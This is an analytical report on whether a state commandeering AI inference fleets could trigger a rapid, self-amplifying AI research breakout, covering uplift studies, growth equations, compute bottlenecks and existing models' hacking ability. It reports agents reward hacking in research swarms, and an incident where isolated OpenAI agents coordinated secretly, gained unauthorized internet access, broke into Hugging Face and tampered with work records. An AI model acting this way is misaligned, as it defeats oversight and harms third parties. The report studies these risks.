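METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task, on which progress is easy to measure. It compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

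In contrast to METR's finding at Anthropic, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

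Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International reported in November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been talking about newer work or using the term loosely. The October report deserves more weight, at least for the period it covers, because it contains figures, which his published remarks lack.

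Anthropic may be ahead in automating research, or its measure may respond more strongly to the kind of work that AI does well. Even Anthropic's result is only partly relevant to a breakout, because during that year the company trained new models, used them for research and added computing power. Its doubling is evidence about that full loop, and much weaker evidence about a state that keeps today's weights or makes only small updates to them.

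### Teams of agents

Most of these measurements cover single agents or people with AI assistants, but a breakout would need very large numbers of agents to work together with little supervision. Agents can do this well if a computer can check their results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model well when its only teacher is a weaker one. Weak teaching leaves a gap between what the strong model does and what it could do. Human researchers had closed 23 percent of that gap in a week, while the copies closed 97 percent in about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

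The copies had a target score throughout, and some tried to raise it by cheating. When Wen and colleagues then applied the best method to one of Anthropic's commercial models, they found no significant improvement. This result is a warning for any breakout program, because such a program can run small experiments in huge numbers, but its goal is to improve its largest models.

Agents have had a more complete success in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' task was to express the argument, with everything it depends on, in a form that software can verify line by line.

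Formal proof work suits a large team of agents because a proof checker replaces most of the supervision. One agent can prove a small step while others rely on it, and they don't have to trust each other's work because the checker rejects bad steps. Some AI research is almost as easy to check. For example, if a program rewrites the code that runs a model, it can test automatically whether the new version is faster and gives the same output. Most AI experiments are harder to check because the result depends on random variation and on whether the test measures what the researchers care about.

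Cheating can spread among agents without a reliable check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and agents that had started cheating kept doing so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

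Cheating is a serious problem for a research program that leaves its model's weights unchanged, because the written notes that spread useful methods between copies of the model also spread cheats. The program could isolate the copies, but then each would have to rediscover what the others already know.

Telling agents to work separately may not stop them from coordinating either. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were working on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents set up a makeshift message board to coordinate, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their work.

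Careful design can reduce cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their instructions and tasks to discourage it, had an AI auditor examine every run, and confirmed each suspected case by hand. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the current frontier models. But the agents worked on only eight well-prepared tasks, and people still had to read the flagged cases. A fleet of agents doing the work of a million researchers would produce far more suspicious results than any staff could read, so it would need AI auditors, which might make the same mistakes as the agents they audit.

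Cheating is the extreme form of a more general problem, which is that automated research improves whatever the program measures. A million copies told to raise a model's score on programming tests will probably raise it. But the government behind a breakout wants capabilities it can't test quickly and reliably, such as better judgment about military strategy or the ability to invent new weapons. Even honest agents could therefore keep raising scores while adding little of the capability the scores were meant to represent.

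### What today's models could take over

A fleet of current models could do most of the work of carrying out AI research. It could write and test code, launch experiments and monitor them for faults, tune training settings, and try many combinations of published methods. On small problems with a clear score, it could also choose the experiments, at a fraction of the cost of experts. Models would still need human help with difficult debugging and complex inference code, though they may need less if automated tests can check their fixes.

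People would still have to choose the goals and the measures of success, decide which small results justify a large experiment, and notice when a rising score no longer reflects real progress. The evidence that models are weak at these tasks is thinner than the evidence that they are good at programming, because it comes from a few small tests and companies' accounts of their own practice. It also suggests that models are steadily improving at them.

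A breakout program would therefore depend on a small group of people. The frontier labs have about 10,000 staff, so if AI did the work of a million researchers, each staff member would have to direct the work of 100. One researcher directed dozens of agents in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests that this is almost manageable when software does the checking. In open-ended research, the staff would soon have more results than they could judge, and many copies of the models would have to wait for decisions or continue without them.

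Lifland and colleagues expect this dependence to end in 2027, when they forecast AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and the labs would presumably reach that point with models they haven't trained yet.

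## What limits research by many copies

A government that took over an inference fleet could have the equivalent of millions of AI researchers within weeks, but progress would not speed up in proportion. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Most new ideas also need testing, which uses the same chips that the AI researchers run on. Some steps can't start until others finish, however many copies are available.

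### The growth model

Chan and colleagues analyze the feedback loop with an equation that economists use for innovation in general. It describes the state of AI software with a single number, A, for software quality. A rises when developers get the same results from less computation, or better results from the same amount. How fast it rises depends on the present level of A and on the amount of research labor, E:

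dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When both exponents are 1, labor must double each time software quality doubles to maintain the same percentage growth.

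In ordinary research, E is a number of people and grows slowly. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. If better software halves the cost of running a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If better software makes training more efficient instead, the developer gets more capable models from the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that this adds proportionally to the effective number of researchers, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Either way, E is a constant multiple of A, and the equation becomes:

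growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the time in which software improvements alone have recently doubled the efficiency of training. Adding up the nine doublings gives:

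4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point software quality would be about 500 times today's, and progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that AI research is fully automated from the first day, with no shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It also starts from today's pace, but the early doublings could be quicker because full automation would provide far more researchers than the labs employ. If the formula held indefinitely, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, so the formula must stop holding before then.

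The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that λ cannot exceed 1 in the economist Charles Jones's original version of the equation. If λ is 1 and β is proportionally lower, r stays the same, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

### How well anyone knows r

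The two exponents are averages of estimates for three fields of AI by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared how fast software improved in each field with how fast research effort grew, measured by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 percent interval is 1.07 to 3.21, so even its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below the threshold, so the data for both fields are compatible with progress that fades.

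Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers misses. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. The growth rates they give for it imply an r of about 0.96.

Both measures come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, improves performance much more in large training runs than in small ones. A breakout program would have a fixed stock of chips, so its r could be lower than the historical r. But most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools, which a breakout program could use most easily, so the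 true r could be higher.

### The loop with the weights unchanged

People still do part of the research in today's labs, so the loop is weaker than it would be under full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates its strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The paper calculates that progress would sustain itself if each point on the index raised research productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported that a model released in the same period made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were right, the gain would be only about 9 percent per point. They add that this figure is probably rising.

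That loop runs through new models. In the unchanged-weights case there are none, and E can grow only through cheaper inference and better tools.

More efficient inference fits Chan and colleagues' equation well, since it lets the same chips run more copies. But existing estimates of r are for training efficiency, and nobody knows whether research into inference has similar returns. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but some of that fall came from better chips and some from newly trained, smaller models that do the same work. A program that trains no models and buys no chips can't use either of these.

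AI can still write faster code, but there is a limit to how much faster the code can get. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already reaches 50 percent of the possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts" in areas like this, where results are easy to check. They expect each spurt to end when the remaining costs lie in parts that AI does not improve.

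Cheaper copies also stop helping when the remaining work is work that they cannot do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency is the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Because research needs all of its tasks, those left to people hold up the rest. With the value that Tadepalli uses for how strongly tasks depend on each other, an unlimited number of copies could multiply the output of a purely human staff by at most:

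(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^2.56

The ceiling is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90 percent. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for work that AI completed largely by itself is a different measure, but as a rough guide it would give a ceiling of about 2.2.

Tadepalli finds that a software-driven explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, which means the returns for each must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide intervals. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations, but these leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments. The capability estimate is based on progress across successive models, and a program with unchanged weights would miss most of that progress. It would have to rely mainly on efficiency, where the estimated return is close to the threshold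 even when developers can train new models.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that tasks that resist automation do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. But that result also relies on a richer economy paying for more research, which would take too long to help a breakout lasting months. Automation might advance fast enough in the small-update case, since post-training can teach a model new tasks. With unchanged weights, only better tools could extend what the copies can do.

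A breakout could still produce a burst of progress without any feedback. Suppose the redirected fleet makes research ten times as fast as today, after all bottlenecks, and research effort then stays constant. With β at about 1, software quality rises by the same absolute amount every month. After about six months it would be ten times as high as at the start, compared with 2.5 times on the current trend. By then the percentage growth rate would have fallen back to today's, and it would keep falling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different model in which more computing power and effort can also speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion, but a breakout is still possible because it needs only enough progress to reach a destabilizing capability.

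### Experiments as a bottleneck

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to research labor, L, and the computing power available for research, K:

research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. When σ is below 1, labor and computing power are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so enough labor can make up for a lack of computing power.

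Small differences in σ have large effects. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1. With a σ of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2KL/(K+L). Ten times as many researchers then raise research effort by a factor of 1.82, and no number of researchers can more than double it. With a σ of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L, so a millionfold increase in researchers raises research effort a thousandfold. The table shows how much research effort increases as researchers are added while computing power stays fixed.

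| Elasticity σ | 1,000 times the researchers | 1,000,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | no ceiling |

Since the central workforce estimate is thousands of times the staff of a leading lab, the column for a thousandfold increase is the closest to a breakout. The value of 0.83 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. That value puts the ceiling at about 30, which would still be a huge gain for a program aimed at one large burst of progress.

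The last value in the table, 2.58, is one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A lab that can easily replace people with chips should respond by using far more computing power per employee. The estimate is high because the four labs did this.

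The other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. As those models grew, these experiments became more expensive, even though each arithmetic operation became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity (σ) of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

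The range from zero to 2.58 covers nearly every position in the debate, and the data are too weak to narrow it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every lab in every year. In effect, this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the lower estimate is supposed to measure how much that number matters. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent.

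The higher estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but any value below 1 limits what extra researchers can achieve. With equal weights, that limit would be roughly 300-fold, which is high enough to leave room for a breakout.

A ceiling matters more to the feedback loop than to a single burst. Whitfill and Wu find that with σ below 1 and a fixed number of chips, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and so quickly that human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill work through the intermediate case, where σ is 1 and computing power has about two-thirds of the weight. This cuts r to a third of its value, lowering their estimates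 from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the loop fades.

### Copies and experiments on the same chips

In practice, a breakout program would run its AI researchers and their experiments on the same stock of chips, so running more copies would leave fewer chips for experiments.

With equal weights, the best division is half the chips for copies and half for experiments. If the program gave 90 percent of its chips to copies, it would do 40 percent less research at a σ of 1, and 64 percent less at a σ of 0.5. Running a very large number of copies can therefore be a mistake. If faster code doubles the number of copies that a chip can run, and experiments are the scarcer input, the program should use part of the gain to move chips to experiments.

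Labs started out using nearly all their research computing for experiments and have been shifting more of it to AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for the share itself, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to a good balance between agents and experiments.

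The competition for chips would also be more or less severe depending on whether the model's weights stay unchanged or receive small updates. Much of what labs call experimenting is training, usually of models they never release. The unchanged-weights case excludes these experiments, which leaves tests of faster code, new tools and new ways of organizing the copies. Many such tests need little computing power, so the program might have enough chips for them, but the copies would have a much narrower range of questions to work on. In the small-update case, they could also study training methods, but would then need far more computing power for experiments.

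### Working in parallel and waiting for results

Even with plenty of chips, researchers can duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that write the same paper add only one paper to human knowledge. Extra researchers help if someone can divide the work into different useful parts, have teams do them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, parallelization technology.

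With enough researchers, the growth equation would allow software quality to double in ten minutes. In Trammell's model, by contrast, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If that technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later. If the technology only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

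Nobody has measured which of these applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. He expects a large one-time improvement when AI replaces people, because copies are easier to coordinate and can share code and experiment logs directly. A breakout program would get this improvement immediately, and over a few months it could matter more than the long-run limit.

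Each step of a training run uses the result of the step before, so more chips can run more experiments at once but cannot shorten each one indefinitely. Sequential work like this limits the speed of the whole project. If a tenth of the work has to happen in order at a fixed speed, no number of researchers can finish the project more than ten times as fast.

The time each round takes also limits the feedback loop as a whole. Ord calls this the generation time. He proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. If the generation time stops shrinking and each round brings the same percentage improvement, progress becomes fast but steady exponential growth, then levels off as the possible improvements run out.

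A minimum time for each round of research could make the 17-month calculation wrong. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling in about two weeks. If every round took at least a month, progress could not exceed 4.5 times today's pace unless some rounds brought more than one doubling.

In Burtsev's model, delay limits how fast research gains can grow. The model has a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one round to the next. However much research effort the program adds, their growth rate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a gain takes at least five months to double if the delay is three months, and at least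 12 days if the delay is one week.

The program would therefore benefit from short rounds, but their length depends on the kind of work. Ord says a round takes months when the work is designing a better initial training process, and seconds when it is designing a better scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions. Scaffold work does not require changing the weights, so a program that leaves the weights unchanged can have some of the shortest rounds. But Ord thinks a fixed model that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold would make some improvements and then very probably stall. Small updates to the weights could keep the loop going longer, but each would require waiting for a round of post-training.

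### Making experiments cheaper

The experiment bottleneck would be less serious if researchers could learn more from small tests. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a lab that can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size, which lets it run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size experiment. Researchers already use small training runs to predict some properties of large ones. Better prediction would give a breakout program a one-time gain, but the copies would have to keep improving at it to keep the loop accelerating.

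In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time of the best human attempts, which is some evidence that AI can use less computing power for experiments. But this skill improved from one model to the next, so the result is better evidence of what a new model can add than of what an existing model could achieve by itself.

Small experiments can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that algorithms for initial training improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the most valuable improvements would therefore look minor in a small experiment, and a program that relied on such experiments might discard them. Small experiments can also overstate an improvement. The best method from Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments brought no significant improvement in a commercial model.

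Better software can also lower the cost of an experiment without making it smaller. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If an improvement halves the cost of both copies and experiments, the program can run twice as many of each. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, because both inputs have doubled.

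Whitfill and Wu answer that savings like these do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms also raise the standard for what counts as near the frontier. This is a good objection for a lab preparing to train a much stronger model, but it applies less to a breakout program trying to improve the models it already has, because its experiments could stay the same size while needing less compute.

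In the small-update case, much of the computing goes to inference, because reinforcement learning needs many recorded attempts at tasks, called rollouts, which the model produces through inference. Faster inference code would therefore reduce the chip time needed for both the copies and their experiments, until the code approached the limits of the chips.

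## Raising capability with the weights unchanged

A research program that trains no models can still get better results from the ones it has. It can let them use more tokens on each problem, run them with better software, and reduce the compute needed per token so that the same chips produce more tokens.

### More attempts at the same problem

Test-time reasoning can take the form of one long line of thought or of many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

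1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance within 500. A national program could easily run that many attempts on an important problem. Even if each attempt used 500,000 tokens, the equivalent of a researcher's full day of work, 500 attempts would use only 0.0025 percent of the ten trillion tokens that OpenAI's fleet can generate daily.

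The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. More attempts help only if p is above zero, meaning that the model has some chance of succeeding on each one. Finally, someone or something has to recognize the correct answer among the wrong ones.

An early experiment in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the value of p matters. A model trying to fix real software bugs fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250 attempts each, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 percent. If the model had had a 15.9 percent chance on every bug, 20 attempts each would have fixed 97 percent of them. Its chances must have been good on some bugs and close to zero on many others, where extra attempts were nearly useless.

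Right answers get harder to recognize as a model produces them less often. Suppose a model is right once in 100 attempts, and an automatic check accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will then be wrong. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, about 90 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong. Using many copies of a model on very hard problems therefore requires checks that are nearly as reliable as a proof checker.

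### Where the gains flatten

The most thorough recent evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. They gave models far more tokens than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly, and had them summarize their earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows how much the average score rose on five benchmarks between the top of the usual token budget and the new limit.

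| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
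| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam the budget grew 78-fold, so each tenfold increase added only about 6 points. HealthBench scores stopped rising before the usual budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled the already generous budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there are weak evidence of what a tenfold increase would do. TerminalBench scores were still rising at the limit for every model, and so were scores on a set of short hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens.

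Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points without it. A breakout program could give its copies this kind of feedback on code, but rarely on open research questions.

The same experiments also show that repeated attempts are not always independent. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31 percent of the runs with feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer after the feedback had marked it wrong. Only 0.3 percent ended because the model ran out of tokens. More chips would not have helped the runs that repeated a wrong answer unless the program also made the model try something else.

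Separate runs are one way to get more variety. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens among ten separate runs and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath it rose by only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse than with a single long run. In general, newer models gained less from splitting the tokens. This is inconvenient for a breakout program, because an inference fleet can supply a million separate runs, but a long run takes time however many chips are available.

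The source of recent progress is a bigger problem for the unchanged-weights case. McFadyen and colleagues compared models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and found that the newer ones improved mainly by solving harder problems and solving them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens on some benchmarks but not on others. New weights therefore raised p on problems where older models had little or no chance, and an older model could not have matched this just by trying more often.

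### Ord's argument about reasoning and reinforcement learning

Ord gives a reason to expect more capability from fixed weights. In October 2025 he argued that when companies use reinforcement learning to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, most of the improvement comes from longer reasoning, which the training makes useful. In one early case, the trained model did somewhat better than the original when both wrote answers of the same length, and much better when it reasoned for about 30 times as long.

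He then compared the gains from using more computation for reasoning and for reinforcement learning, based on results OpenAI had published for a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Using 100 times as much computation for reasoning raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much computation.

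If Ord is right, a program that trains nothing loses only the weaker of the two methods, and it starts with models that have already learned to use long reasoning. But his estimates come from a few charts of 2024 and 2025 models, some with no numbers on the computation axis. The gains from extra tokens were also much smaller on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam than in the competition.

Ord also points out that a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time it uses the model. For a breakout program, longer reasoning means a smaller workforce. If every task took 100 times as many tokens, the central estimate of 20 million researchers would shrink to 200,000. That is still 20 times the staff of the frontier labs, so a program could reasonably accept a smaller workforce for problems on which longer reasoning helps.

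### Better software around the model

Much of what a model can do depends on its scaffold. The scaffold can give the model a web browser or a place to run code, store notes for it to look up later, and divide a large task among several copies of the model.

Dividing a task helps most when the program can check each part separately. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing all ten in one attempt is one in ten billion. If a reliable check confirms each step before the model starts the next, the model will need an average of 100 single-step attempts to finish the task. Better organization can therefore let a model solve a problem that it would almost never solve in one attempt.

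*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), written before reasoning models became common, estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement as each such method. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. An agent system that gave subtasks to copies of a model and let them learn from mistakes was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase on a programming test, though it made inference about 80 times as expensive.

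These figures overstate what a breakout program could gain now. Several of the methods, such as teaching a model to use a browser, wouldn't qualify here because they changed the model's weights, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Others, such as asking a model to think step by step, are now part of how companies build their models, so a program can't get the same improvement from them again. The estimates also apply to particular benchmarks, whereas more training usually improves a model across many tasks.

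AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows what the software around a model can add when a computer can score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a collection of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats with the best of them. The programs improve without any change to the language model. But a person typically supplies the evaluator, so the system can only search for things that someone already knows how to measure.

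Building such a system does not require a leading lab. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that works with models anyone can download. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. States that are behind in models could therefore use this kind of search too, so a leading state could not expect to keep it to itself.

### Making inference cheaper

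AlphaEvolve was also an early example of AI making AI computation more efficient. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23 percent. It also made the code for FlashAttention, a widely used method for the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, up to 32.5 percent faster. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

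Gains like these are smaller when measured across a whole system. The 23 percent improvement to the kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1 percent, which implies that the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. If the attention step took up half of a model's running time, making it 32.5 percent faster would let the same chips run about 14 percent more copies.

Later results are larger but mostly come from other kinds of software. According to a daily.dev summary of a more recent Google DeepMind post, AlphaEvolve has improved circuit designs for Google's next AI chips and cut the storage space that software takes up by 9 percent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to train models of the forces between atoms four times as fast. Experts had probably spent much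 less time tuning this code than Gemini's. A breakout program would mostly be working on inference code that the labs have already tuned heavily, and it couldn't wait for new chips.

A government that took over an inference fleet could save more by using cheaper models for easier work. It would have several existing models to choose from, and switching between them requires no training. The Decoder reports that a hacking test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices are only a rough guide to the chip time a model needs, and the cheapest model may not do the job as well.

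More efficient inference is unlikely to upset the balance of power by itself. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so China would need a sevenfold improvement in efficiency to match it, even if the United States made no improvement of its own. None of AlphaEvolve's improvements to AI code has come close to that. More efficient inference would also do little for the quality of each answer. On the curve Ord describes, doubling the number of tokens for each problem would add about 9 points to a model's competition score. The efficiency gains matter mainly because they add to the larger effect of redirecting the computing fleet.

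### Cyberattacks with models that already exist

A state might not need any of these improvements if its models can already do something a rival considers unacceptable. The best evidence for this concerns cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

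GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The Astra models also did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools.

The test was easier than a real attack. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Its software was missing recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections. The results therefore don't show whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. But AISI considers them "a floor, not a ceiling", and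 better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on them.

AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not apply to the public versions. This limitation matters less when the attacker is a government that can give the company orders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI already offers approved security users a version that refuses fewer requests. A government could start with that version instead of training a new one.

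OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating, particularly on the second criterion.

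Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the model still failed more than 60 percent of the challenges.

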